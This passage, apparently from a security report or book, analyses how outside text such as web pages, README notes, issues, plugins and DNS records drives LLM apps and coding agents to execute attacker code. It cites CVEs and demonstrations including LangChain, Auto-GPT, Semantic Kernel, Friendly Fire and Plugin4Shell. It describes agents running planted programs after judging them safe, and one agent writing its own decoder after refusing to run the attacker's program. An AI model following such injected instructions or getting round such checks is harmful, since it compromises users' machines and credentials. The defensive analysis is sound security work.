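Still, the argument is right that developers never relied on reading alone. They also relied on delay, fixed files, known publishers and test servers. A team can keep some of these without reading more code. For example, the finance team could have its harness save every program before running it, and could give the agent a copy of the spreadsheet instead of the original.

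## How does outside text reach an interpreter inside an application?

The finance analyst's reporting page uses a library that has a model turn questions into Python code and then runs it. A supplier who has never seen the page can still influence that code through the delivery notes in the table.

People who can type questions into an application have a more direct route to its interpreter. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a website that solves maths problems by having a model write code. A visitor could word a problem so that the model writes code to encrypt a connected database, and the website would run that code.

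### The path from source to sink

Security researchers describe such flaws as a path from a source, where untrusted data enters a program, to a sink, where the data has an effect. When a model is between the two, the path usually has four steps, and a defence has to block at least one of them.

| Link | On the reporting page | A defence that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text enters the model's input | The library sends rows that include delivery notes | Send only the columns the question needs |
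| The model's output carries the text's influence | The model follows the supplier's instructions when it writes Python | Train the model to ignore such instructions, or filter them out |
| A sink executes the output | The library passes the Python to `exec()` | Replace Python with a few fixed operations, or check each value before using it |
| The running code has privileges | The code can read the customer database | Run the code in a sandbox that holds only a copy of the spreadsheet |

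Some of these defences are more reliable than others. If the library never sends the delivery notes to the model, instructions in them can't affect the code it writes. Training and filters only make the model less likely to follow those instructions, so an attacker can keep trying new wordings. A sandbox limits what hostile code can reach, but the code still runs and could report false totals.

Liu, Deng and colleagues formally define the flaw in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2024). A library function is vulnerable if it accepts a user's input, uses a model, and eventually passes code from either the model's response or the input itself to a function that executes it. The definition includes the input itself because an outsider's text sometimes reaches the executing function without passing through the model's output.

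### A hostile program or a mishandled value

On the maths website, the model writes the hostile program. In other applications, the model only fills in a value, and code a developer wrote in advance mishandles it.

Suppose the finance team's agent has a tool that prints a supplier's statement. The tool builds a shell command by pasting in the supplier's name. Shells treat certain characters as separators between commands, so a supplier can add a command of its own by including those characters in its name. The model has only copied a name from the spreadsheet into the right field, as the team wanted, without writing a program.

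A developer can fix this tool with ordinary secure programming. For example, the tool could check the name against the team's list of suppliers, or pass it to the printing program as data instead of pasting it into a command. Either fix works even if an injection influenced the model's choice of name.

Developers have no such check when the model is supposed to write Python, because a hostile program can be just as valid as a helpful one. They have to give the model something more limited than Python or isolate the code it writes.

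### Templates and stored objects

Some sinks execute text even though that isn't their main purpose. A template is a document with gaps for a program called a template engine to fill, such as a letter with a space for the supplier's name. Some engines also evaluate expressions in the template, for example to add up a total. The engine normally treats model text placed in a gap as plain text, but if the application uses the model's text as the template itself, the engine evaluates any expressions in it, and an unsafe engine may let them run arbitrary code. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this among the flaws that unchecked model output can trigger.

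Deserialisation, which rebuilds a program's objects from stored data, can also run code. Data in Python's pickle format, for example, can specify functions to call during the rebuild. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this danger for agents that install "skills", add-on packages from a marketplace. If the agent's loader unpickles a malicious package, the package's code may run as soon as the agent loads it.

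This kind of attack can work regardless of how the model behaves. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, that could let a crafted model file execute code while the library was loading it. Training a model to resist injections can't prevent this, because the code runs before the model produces any output.

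### LangChain's calculator

LangChain is an open-source library for building applications on language models. Its calculator function, LLMMathChain, was meant to make up for models' unreliable arithmetic, as was PAL, a 2022 method in which a model writes a program and Python does the arithmetic. LLMMathChain passed the model's output to Python's `exec()` without restricting the code to arithmetic.

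Anyone who could send the application a question could attempt an attack, because the question was the entry point. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting langchain package* (2023) includes a demonstration in which the supposed math problem is a request for the application's OpenAI access key. GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) lists langchain versions up to 0.0.131 as affected. (CVE numbers identify publicly reported security flaws.) Snyk advises developers to upgrade to 0.0.142 or later.

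A calculator needs only numbers and some mathematical operations, but replacing `exec()` with a narrower evaluator can leave the same flaw. Five months after the first advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) reported that an attacker could run code in LangChain 0.0.245 through the `evaluate` function of numexpr, a library for numerical expressions. LangChain's developers released a patch in version 0.0.308, which made numexpr optional.

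Liu, Deng and colleagues found that, like the calculator, LangChain's functions for asking questions about tables and CSV files executed model-written Python without checking it. PALChain, LangChain's version of PAL, did the same. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39659* (2023) lists LangChain 0.0.325 as the first version without the flaw in the Python tool that the table functions use.

The calculator flaw is known from demonstrations. In February 2025, OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-29374* still listed its exploitation as "none". That is weak evidence that nobody exploited it, because an attack could easily go unnoticed if the application didn't save the code it ran.

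### Auto-GPT and the hostile web page

Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) gives the details of the Auto-GPT attack that Sotiropoulos uses as an example. The attack used a web page containing instructions in text too small for a human visitor to see.

Auto-GPT gave the agent's main model a summary of the page, written in a separate model call. The summary tended to lose details, which made it difficult to get exact code to the main model and gave the agent a little accidental protection. But the harness also added the page's first five links word for word, so text inside a link bypassed the summary and arrived unchanged. After about a day's work on the wording, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

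The model, GPT-4, sometimes rewrote the attacker's script to print downloaded code instead of executing it. It never did this when Positive Security used a different command to execute the code. Positive Security concluded that the model was avoiding a function that programmers often warn against, and had little understanding of the danger.

Auto-GPT ran the attacker's code through a command that saved Python to a file and executed it. By default, Auto-GPT asked the user to approve each command, so the attack worked only if the user had turned on auto-run mode, approved several steps in advance or approved the hostile command itself. Positive Security also found that the model's output could change the colour of console text. An attacker might have used this to imitate Auto-GPT's own messages and ask for approval, but the researchers only managed to turn some text green.

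Two further flaws could let the code reach the host. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) describes one in *CVE-2023-37273*. If a user started Auto-GPT from a copy of its source folder, hostile code in the container could overwrite the container's own configuration file and shut Auto-GPT down. The code would control the host once the user restarted the agent.

The other flaw affected people who ran Auto-GPT itself outside a container, with only the Python it generated running in a temporary one. According to the Open Source Vulnerabilities database's *CVE-2023-37274*, Auto-GPT didn't check the file name that the model supplied when saving this Python. A crafted name could overwrite Python files outside the agent's workspace, including Auto-GPT's own. Apart from the unchecked file name, the attack relied on a hostile program.

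Auto-GPT's developers fixed the problems with the console messages, the container configuration and the file name in version 0.4.3. These repairs mostly limited what hostile code could reach. Web pages could still influence the code that the agent ran. Positive Security, whose work was a demonstration, listed that problem as affecting all versions if the user gave approval.

### Semantic Kernel's hotel search

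Three years later, Microsoft's security researchers found similar problems in Semantic Kernel, the company's own open-source framework for building agents. Microsoft's *When Prompts Become Shells*, published on 7 May 2026, describes two flaws.

To demonstrate one of them, the researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool with "Paris" as the city. The tool then builds a filter, which is a line of Python that picks out the matching records:

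```
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

Semantic Kernel created this line by pasting the city between quotation marks, and ran it with `eval()`, another Python function that executes text. Even an honest request could cause trouble. The apostrophe in L'Aquila, an Italian city, would end the quotation early:

```
lambda x: x.city == 'L'Aquila'
```

Python would try to read the rest of the name as code and stop with an error. An attacker's "city" would end the quotation in the same way and continue with valid Python.

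The framework's developers had anticipated such an attack. Before running a filter, Semantic Kernel checked that it was a single expression of the expected kind and searched it for dangerous names. It also removed Python's built-in functions from the environment where the filter ran. Microsoft's researchers still bypassed these defenses, because there are many ways to reach the same function in Python and the list of forbidden names didn't cover them all.

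In version 1.39.4 of the Python package, the developers mainly switched from blocking dangerous code to allowing safe code. A filter may now contain comparisons, logic, arithmetic, fixed values and calls to approved functions, and the only standalone name it may use is the name of the record it is checking. For a default filter like the one above, ordinary code could have compared the two city names without `eval()`.

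The attack worked only if the attacker could influence the agent's input and the agent had a search tool that used Semantic Kernel's in-memory store with default settings. Cantina, a security company, relays NVD's advice not to use that store in production before upgrading.

### A file that runs later

The other Semantic Kernel flaw let an attacker escape a sandbox. A plugin ran model-written Python in an isolated environment on Microsoft's cloud. It moved files in and out using helper functions that ran on the host, outside the sandbox.

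In the .NET version of the framework, a developer had accidentally labelled the download helper as a tool for the model. The model could therefore choose where on the host to save a file, and the helper accepted any location. In Microsoft's attack, an injected prompt made the agent create a malicious script inside the sandbox. The agent then downloaded it into the host's Windows Startup folder, where Windows would run it the next time the user signed in.

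The sink on the host was a function that writes files. It executed nothing itself, and the harmful code would run only after the turn ended, so a monitor that watched only for commands during the turn could miss the attack.

The developers removed the label, so the model can no longer call the helper. They also added a check that restricts where the helper can save files when a developer's own code calls it. Version 1.71.0 contains the fix. A related upload function could copy private files in the opposite direction, from the host into the sandbox.

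In Microsoft's demonstration of the hotel-search flaw, a single prompt opened the Windows calculator on the agent's machine. Microsoft reported no real attacks through either flaw. CraftedSignal's *AI Agent Frameworks Vulnerable to RCE via Prompt Injection* (2026) rates both flaws 9.9 out of 10 for severity and marks both as absent from the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Upgrading does not reveal whether someone attacked an agent earlier, so Microsoft advises operators to check whether the agent's process started unexpected programs while the agent was vulnerable.

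Microsoft argues that the model "isn't the issue", because it turned language into tool calls as designed, and that the fault lies in the software that used the results without checking them. This is convincing for the city name and the file location, since ordinary checks can fix both tools whatever the model does. The argument is less convincing when an application has a model write whole programs, because a model that reliably ignored outsiders' instructions would prevent the attack. Developers don't have such a model, so they still have reason to follow Microsoft's advice and treat anything the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

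### AutoJack and the local connection

In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an attack called AutoJack, in which the hostile command never passes through the model's output. The target was AutoGen Studio, a prototyping interface for AutoGen, Microsoft Research's multi-agent framework. AutoGen Studio runs on a developer's machine and accepts connections from other programs there. Developers often treat local connections as safe, but an agent that browses the web brings outside pages and their scripts onto the machine.

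Microsoft's researchers built an agent that summarises web pages and gave it the address of a page they controlled. When the agent's browser opened the page, a script on it connected to AutoGen Studio and supplied a command. AutoGen Studio ran the command under the developer's account, opening the Windows calculator. The attacker needs no password, and the user doesn't have to do anything after the agent loads the page (The Hacker News, 2026).

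Three checks should have prevented this:

- **Where the connection came from.** AutoGen Studio accepted connections only from pages belonging to the same machine. Microsoft reports that the agent's browser satisfied this check because it ran there. The explanation seems incomplete, since browsers normally report the website a page came from, wherever the browser is running.
- **Who was connecting.** The login system skipped this type of connection because the component that received it was supposed to do its own check. That component had no such check, so turning on logins didn't help.
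- **What the connection could start.** AutoGen Studio was supposed to start programs that offer tools to agents. It had no allowlist and would start any program that the connection named.

The model only decides to open the page, and a normal request for a summary is enough to make it do so. A filter that searched the model's output for dangerous commands would find only a web address.

AutoGen Studio's maintainers stopped letting the script supply a command when it opens the connection. A separate request now stores the command in advance, and the connection can refer to it only by a session identifier. The login system covers both steps. Microsoft also recommends running the browsing agent under a different user account from the developer's, or in a container.

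AutoJack was a demonstration on development code. Microsoft says no published package contained the vulnerable connection, so the flaw affected only people who built AutoGen Studio from source during a limited period.

### Searching for more paths

Individual cases don't show how common these flaws are. Several research groups have built tools to look for them, with different starting points.

Liu, Deng and colleagues' tool, LLMSmith, starts at functions that execute code, such as `exec()`, and works backwards through the program to the functions that application developers call. In 11 frameworks, it found 51 such routes. The researchers then tested them by hand and identified 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed RCE and one allowed reading and writing files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them. (*A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports earlier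 figures from the project, with 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks.)

An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 flaws through a prompt. Two of the others involved loading a file, and one involved a direct request to Langflow, a tool for building workflows around models. Some flaws remained exploitable despite attempts at protection. PandasAI, for instance, ran generated code in a restricted environment, but the researchers found a way out of it.

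The researchers also tested 51 public applications. Models can invent plausible output, so the researchers first asked each application to calculate things that a model can't work out without running code, such as a hash (a long string computed from some text). Only 20 passed. They achieved RCE in 16 of the 51 and took lasting control of the server in 14.

The 16 are just under a third of the applications tested, but most of those that seemed able to run code. Neither proportion applies to applications in general, because the researchers looked for ones likely to use vulnerable functions. Two applications were protected because they ran the generated code in the visitor's browser instead of on the server, so an attacker who typed a hostile question would run code only on their own computer.

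*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, a tool that runs an agent on many generated prompts and uses the results to choose prompts that come closer to a dangerous function. According to He and colleagues, the tests covered 20 agents. The work has led to 23 CVE numbers. AgentFuzz can show that a prompt actually reaches a dangerous function, but someone has to get each agent running first.

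TaintP2X, the tool built by He and colleagues, examines source code without running it, so it can cover many more projects. It treats the model's output as the untrusted source and traces it to 236 kinds of sink. A model then helps discard false alarms, such as paths where an outsider can't influence the prompt. TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities, compared with 17 for LLMSmith and 7 for AgentFuzz. The other two tools found fewer partly because they often failed to set up the applications for testing.

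He and colleagues then scanned 4,772 open-source repositories. They found 101 suspicious paths in 75 projects, or about 1.6% of the repositories, and 74 of the paths led to code or command execution. Developers had confirmed only seven vulnerabilities and fixed five when the paper appeared. The 1.6% could be too high if many of the unconfirmed paths are false alarms, or too low because the tool missed almost a quarter of the known cases.

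### How often the model is part of the path

A security flaw in AI software does not have to involve a model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers checked the records by hand and judged 116 to be related to language models. In 41 of these, the attack required a model. The other 75 were conventional flaws in software built around models.

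In 20 of the 41 cases, the largest group, an application executed code or an expression that the model had generated. Another seven involved generated database queries, and seven more involved the model's choice of tools or the values it passed to them. The remaining seven concerned how applications displayed or interpreted the model's output. Both the hostile program and the mishandled value are therefore well represented, although the categories don't match them exactly. In a Langroid framework flaw, for example, the model filled in one field of a search plan, and the framework evaluated that field as code.

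About half of the 41 (51.2%) had a "critical" severity rating, a larger share than among the conventional flaws. The paper's abstract and main text give different figures for how much larger.

Ma and colleagues also asked AI agents to repair the 116 flaws, using 20 combinations of agent and model. The agents repaired these flaws less often than conventional vulnerabilities from other sources. On average, 72.3% of their patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests, so a patch often blocked the attack but broke the application, or kept the application working but left it open to attack. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.2-Codex, one of the models tested, so current agents may do better.

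### Why ordinary scanners miss these flaws

Some code scanners, such as Semgrep and CodeQL, can trace untrusted data through a program. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) explains why they have trouble with models. They can't see how a model turns its input into its output, and they don't treat the output as untrusted. A path from a web page to a shell therefore seems to end at the model. (Tracking outside data while an agent runs is a separate defence, with its own difficulties.)

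Zhang and colleagues measured how much scanners miss in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and can use its shell, files, browser and messaging accounts. They collected 446 security advisories for OpenClaw that came with the vulnerable source code. Command injection accounted for 30, and the largest category, with 77, was authorisation bypass, which lets someone do something they have no permission to do. Most of these flaws were in the software around the model, which can be unsafe even if the model behaves well.

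The researchers used the older advisories to write new scanning rules for agent software, then tested the rules on 217 later ones. With its standard rules, Semgrep detected 21.7% of the later flaws and CodeQL detected 13.8%. With the new rules added, Semgrep detected 66.8% and CodeQL 75.1%. The test was lenient, because it counted any warning in a file that the developers later repaired as a detection. The tools did worst on incomplete lists of forbidden items, the weakness in Semantic Kernel's hotel search, and neither found more than half of those even with the new rules.

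The new rules also produced many false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues scanned OpenClaw's current code and checked 50 of the warnings by hand, only six were real problems. At that rate, a developer would have to read about eight warnings to find each flaw.

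## How does a coding agent come to run an outsider's commands?

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor need a shell to read and edit a project's files, install packages and run tests. A scanner that flagged every path from a model's output to a shell would therefore flag every coding agent. Since that path is there by design, the risk depends on who can influence the commands.

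Besides the developer's request, a coding agent reads a great deal of text that other people wrote, and it may install software from people the developer has never heard of.

### Who can write to what an agent reads

| Entry point | Who can write to it | How it reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Project files, such as documentation, source code and test data | The maintainers, contributors whose changes they accept, and the authors of any outside code the project includes | The agent opens them as it works |
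| Rule files, which hold standing instructions for agents | Anyone who can change the project's files | The harness adds them to the model's input automatically |
| Issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | A developer asks the agent to deal with them, or an automated workflow passes them on |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often anyone who can post there | The agent searches the web or opens a link |
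| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the server that provides the tool | The harness adds them to the model's input so that the model knows what it can call |
| Packages and plugins | The publisher, and anyone who takes over the publisher's account or repository | The agent or the harness installs them, which may run their code |

Attackers don't need access to the developer's machine. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes remote attackers who submit a pull request with doctored documentation, send an email or put up a web page, and then wait for the agent to process it.

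Rule files give an outsider an unusually good way to reach the model, because the harness includes them in every request. A developer might use one to record which test command a project needs. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that all eight coding agents it examined kept rule files in the project folder, and seven added them to the model's input without notifying the user. The paper classes injection through rule files as direct, although the user typed none of the text.

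Hostile text could also reach all eight agents through file contents, and through file names when an agent listed a folder. Seven could read web content, but the user at least had a chance to notice that content coming in.

The table leaves out some less obvious entry points. The Hacker News (2026) mentions an attack in which the security company Tenet planted a fake bug report in Sentry, a service that collects error messages from running software. Agents that read the report while looking for bugs followed the instructions in it.

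### How far an attacker can get

Lee and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, examined whether an attacker could get from hostile text in the model's input to a running command in eight widely used agents. They found 15 security issues across the eight. By combining some of these issues, the researchers ran commands of their choice through five agents and extracted data from anywhere on the user's machine through four. The attacks worked in the agents' default settings and without the user's approval.

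Most of the issues came from lax rules or programming mistakes in the harness, such as letting file tools work outside the project folder. A vendor can fix these without a better model.

The five-out-of-eight figure comes from a 2025 study, so it doesn't estimate how many of today's agents an attacker could take over. The researchers withheld the products' names while vendors dealt with the reports, so readers can't check which ones have improved. Some of the attacks also assume that the attacker already controls files in the project. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but it holds for anyone who downloads a stranger's repository.

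### Three routes to a running command

Suppose the finance analyst finds an open-source program for matching invoices, copies its repository to a laptop and asks a coding agent to get it working. The program's author, or someone who has broken into the author's account, could try several ways to get a command to run on the laptop.

The author could plant a note somewhere in the project that recommends running a certain script, and the agent would do so because running it seems to be part of the task.

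The outsider could also rely on the agent to run the project's normal setup command, as any developer would. That command downloads hostile code from somewhere else and starts it, so the outsider doesn't have to get the model to do anything unusual.

The harness could also start hostile code. When it opens a folder, it may read settings, check the project's history or update plugins. Any of these steps can trigger the code before the model has produced any output.

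A model that is good at recognising suspicious commands offers some protection against planted instructions, but less against a hostile setup command, which looks like thousands of harmless ones. If the harness loads the code, the model's judgement makes no difference, because the model doesn't decide whether the code runs.

### Planted instructions: Friendly Fire

In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published a demonstration called Friendly Fire. The researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, chose a job that vendors advertise, checking someone else's code for security holes.

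Researchers took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and added a few files. One was a script that looked like a routine security check but started a hostile program. They also added a note to the README, a repository's introductory document, recommending the script to anyone about to submit a change. Then they asked a coding agent to test the library's security. The agent read the note, inspected the script and the program, judged them safe and ran them on the host.

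Both agents were in a mode where a separate model, called a classifier, judges whether a command is safe and approves routine commands in place of the user. No check independent of the models established where the program came from, and no fixed rule prevented the agents from running the code they were examining on the host.

The researchers wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also worked, unchanged, on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5 in Codex. In some runs, Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code but ran it anyway. The AI Now Institute reports many successful repetitions but no success rate, so the demonstration is better evidence that the attack transfers between models than that it works reliably.

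The attacker needs to alter code that the user will ask an agent to examine. The agent has to be able to run commands on a machine worth attacking, and it has to be in one of the modes with a classifier. In July, users had to turn those modes on. This last condition is now much easier to meet, because Claude Code's version, Auto Mode, has been the default since mid-August, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

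The attack fell outside both vendors' disclosure policies. The AI Now Institute told the vendors anyway, and its account mentions no reply. The Hacker News reported no attacks outside the laboratory and no patch to wait for, since the weakness is in the design rather than in particular versions. The researchers recommend keeping untrusted data away from any agent that can execute code or reach sensitive systems.

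They also conclude that agents are unsuitable for defensive work in critical infrastructure. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI disagrees in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. He accepts that a model update won't remove the weakness, but he blames setups in which a single process reads untrusted data, runs commands and can reach sensitive systems, with only a classifier as protection.

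Mahammadli's narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. An agent that examined geopy on a disposable machine without passwords might well run the same program, but the attacker would gain much less. The AI Now Institute objects that sandboxes have flaws too, and cites two in Claude Code's sandbox. The warning is fair, although the institute's demonstration didn't include escaping a sandbox.

### An ordinary setup command: the 0DIN demonstration

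A project can be dangerous to an agent even if none of its instructions would look odd to a developer. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) built such a project for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in generative AI.

A developer asks Claude Code to get a project running. Claude Code installs the required packages and tries the program, which stops with an error message naming a setup command. Claude Code runs that command, as most people would. A script behind the command looks up a text record in the domain name system and executes its contents, which gives the attacker an interactive shell under the developer's account. The developer sees only two lines of output: the platform is initialising, and the environment is ready.

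The attacker's final command is in the record, not in the repository, so a scan of the repository doesn't find it. The attacker can also replace the command at any time without changing the project, so an earlier review of the files is little help if the record has changed since.

The setup script is in the repository, so a reviewer who opened it could see that it executes text from the internet, which is suspicious whatever the text is. Hall and Engelbrecht's further claim that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch the attack is therefore too strong.

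The attacker needs a public repository, control of a domain name, and a developer who gives the project to an agent with network access and permission to run setup commands. Nothing checks what the setup command will lead to, and an approval prompt that shows only the command's name gives the developer almost nothing to judge. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the contents of any script that a command starts, and anything the script fetches. The script is easy enough to show, but what it fetches is harder because it can keep fetching things after it has started.

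Hall and Engelbrecht mention no reply from Anthropic and no fix, and neither does SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories*.

A developer who followed the setup notes by hand would have given the attacker the same shell. But a developer might have stopped at the error message and read the script out of curiosity, and using an agent removes that chance.

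An agent that refuses to run an outsider's program may still run the outsider's code. The Next Web describes a demonstration in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger asked Claude Code to summarise a web page. The page led it to download an archive of encoded records and a program to decode them. Claude Code refused to run the program and wrote its own decoder in Python. The decoder itself was fine, but the archive also contained a hostile file with the same name as one of Python's standard modules, and Python loaded that file instead of the real module.

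Rehberger tried three variants five times each, and each worked three or four times. Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase, Anthropic described Auto Mode as a convenience with a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". He recommends running coding agents in a sandbox.

### Code the harness loads: Plugin4Shell

Coding agents accept plugins, which are add-ons that supply extra tools or instructions. Developers usually get them from online marketplaces. A careful marketplace reviews one version of a plugin and pins it by recording that version's 40-character identifier. If the plugin's author later adds something hostile, users should still get the reviewed version.

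AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes how this protection failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each harness requested the pinned version but didn't check which version it had received. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the harness would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. The new code had the same access as the person running the agent.

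The people affected could include those who had been most careful, because their marketplace had reviewed and pinned the plugin as it should.

The attacker must control the repository behind a plugin that the victim uses. AIR Security says the attack requires no action by the user, but Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, adds that this applies when plugins update automatically. In three of the four products, the attack relies on a kind of name that GitHub rejects, so the repository must be on another service. Gemini CLI had a different version of the flaw, which GitHub's restriction didn't prevent.

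The fix is a short check in the harness. After fetching a plugin, the harness compares what it fetched with the pinned identifier and stops if they differ. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic added the fix in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google didn't intend to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Marketplaces can't fully solve the problem for these vendors because the harness fetches the plugins.

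A harness loads more than plugins. In September 2026, *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* (Blake, 2026) covered GitSpawn, a finding by Manifold Security. Many command-line agents run routine checks with the version-control program Git when they start, and in a hostile project those checks can execute an attacker's code.

### The tampered Amazon Q extension

Someone tampered with Amazon's Q coding agent fourteen months before Plugin4Shell. That makes it hard to accept the claim by AIR Security, which sells protection for agent add-ons, that Plugin4Shell is the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem.

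AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that Amazon's build configuration contained a GitHub access token with overly broad permissions. An attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

The code ran when the extension started, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The code was supposed to call Q's command-line agent and give it the attacker's destructive prompt. The attack therefore combined two routes, because software around the model would load hostile code, which would then give the agent planted instructions.

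A user had only to install the affected version and start the editor, though the attack presumably also required the command-line agent on the same machine. No check before release stopped the change, but the attack failed because the attacker's syntax error prevented the call. AWS says that the code changed no customer's environment. AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0.

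### Why agents in build systems are more exposed

Many software projects use a build system, which automatically builds and tests the software when somebody proposes a change. Some projects now run a coding agent in the build system too. GMO Flatt Security describes Claude Code's GitHub Action, which can review code, sort and label issues, and write code in response to comments. In one configuration, a workflow gives the agent an issue number and has it look for duplicates of that issue.

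When an agent runs on a developer's laptop, an attacker has to wait until the developer opens a malicious repository or page. In a build system, a stranger may be able to both start the agent and write the text it reads, because anybody can open an issue on most public projects. The stranger can then choose when the agent runs and try again with different wording.

Nobody is present on a build server to answer an approval prompt, either, so the workflow has to specify in advance what the agent may do. A prompt that would have stopped the attack on a laptop either disappears or blocks the job. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that a hostile repository could run code outside any sandbox after a single keypress on a developer's machine, and without any keypress on a build server.

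The agent may also hold credentials for the project itself. In June 2026, Creative Collaboration's *Claude Code GitHub Action flaw enabled repository hijacking* (2026) reported a flaw that let an attacker pass the permission checks with a fake bot account. An injected prompt then led the agent to reveal a token that allowed changes to the repository. Before Anthropic patched the flaw, one successful injection could have put hostile code into software that other people install, which is far worse than compromising a single laptop.

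At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the company Novee presented similar flaws in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that a single issue filed by a stranger could compromise an automated workflow.

A project might try to protect itself by giving strangers access only to an agent with few permissions. Google's adk-python repository did this and reserved a more powerful agent for maintainers, but the powerful agent still read text from the weaker one. Hyrax (2026) summarises a demonstration by the company Pillar in which instructions in a pull request led the weaker agent to pass a prompt to the stronger one, exposing a GitHub token and a credential for Google's cloud. Google fixed the problem but judged that it didn't qualify for a reward.

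Build systems can also trigger attacks that would otherwise need a person's request. The AI Now Institute points out that some projects accept package updates automatically. If such a project has an agent check each update for tampering, a hostile update could trigger Friendly Fire as soon as it arrived.

### Has a user who trusts a folder accepted the risk?

When a user starts Claude Code in a new folder, it asks whether they trust the folder. Vendors and researchers disagree about how much the user permits by answering "yes".

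For *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, the security company Wiz prepared a project in which an apparent settings file was really a symbolic link, an entry that points to a file elsewhere on the machine. In several products, the user saw a request to edit the settings file, but the edit changed a sensitive file outside the project. One possible target was the list of keys that allow someone to log in to the machine.

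Wiz found variants of the problem in six coding assistants. AWS, Cursor and Google treated it as a vulnerability and fixed it. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but hadn't announced a fix when Wiz published. Anthropic rejected the report as "outside our current threat model", because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit.

This position has some merit. Developers already took a similar risk whenever they built a stranger's project themselves. A harness can't determine whether the project's author is honest, so at some point it has to rely on the user. If the agent asked permission again for every consequence of the user's decision, the original question would serve little purpose.

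But users can consent only to what they know about. Wiz argues that a person who approves an edit to a project's settings has not made a meaningful decision about their login keys. In Wiz's test, Claude Code identified the real target in its reasoning, but the prompt asking the user for permission did not show it.

Anthropic later told Wiz that a warning about such links had shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before the report. This is hard to reconcile with Wiz's own list, where the version for Claude Code is 2.1.42, a later release. Wiz does confirm that versions from 2.1.173 onwards show the warning, which gives users the information Wiz wanted them to have.

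Vendors can also accept responsibility for commands that run after a user agrees to trust a project. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q's editor plugins. If a user opened a hostile project and trusted it when asked, commands in its configuration files could run automatically. AWS gave the flaw a CVE number and fixed it in version 1.65.0.

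The argument from trust is weakest when the user never gave that trust. People usually ask for a security review of a library because they don't yet trust it, and the AI Now Institute says that Friendly Fire works without anyone accepting the folder warning. Accepting the warning also can't reasonably cover a web page the agent finds later, or a text record an attacker edits afterward. In a build system, the maintainer who set up the workflow may have trusted the project's files, but couldn't have assessed an issue that a stranger hadn't written yet.

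A vendor that regards an attack as a vulnerability normally issues a fix and tells users which versions are unsafe. If it considers the attack outside its threat model, or regards the classifier as a convenience, it may do neither, and even a team that updates promptly can remain exposed without knowing it.

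## How often do agents run harmful code?

If a vendor publishes an attack success rate of 2%, that doesn't mean 2% of its users' turns go wrong. It normally means that the model followed 2% of the hostile instructions that testers put in front of it. To estimate harm in use, that rate has to be multiplied by others:

```
harmful runs = files read
             × share of files with hostile text
             × share of those the agent acts on
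             × share of those actions that cause harm
```

Suppose the finance team's agent reads 1,000 supplier files a month. One file in 500 is hostile, the agent follows the instructions in 5% of those, and half of the resulting programs reach something that matters. The team can expect 0.05 harmful runs a month, or one every 20 months. If the team starts accepting files from strangers and one file in 20 is hostile, it can expect more than one harmful run a month, even though the model and its benchmark score haven't changed.

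These numbers are invented, because hardly anyone has measured how often agents encounter hostile text. Benchmarks mostly measure how often agents act on it. Testers supply the text, so the agent always encounters it, and the test environment contains nothing real to damage.

### RedCode

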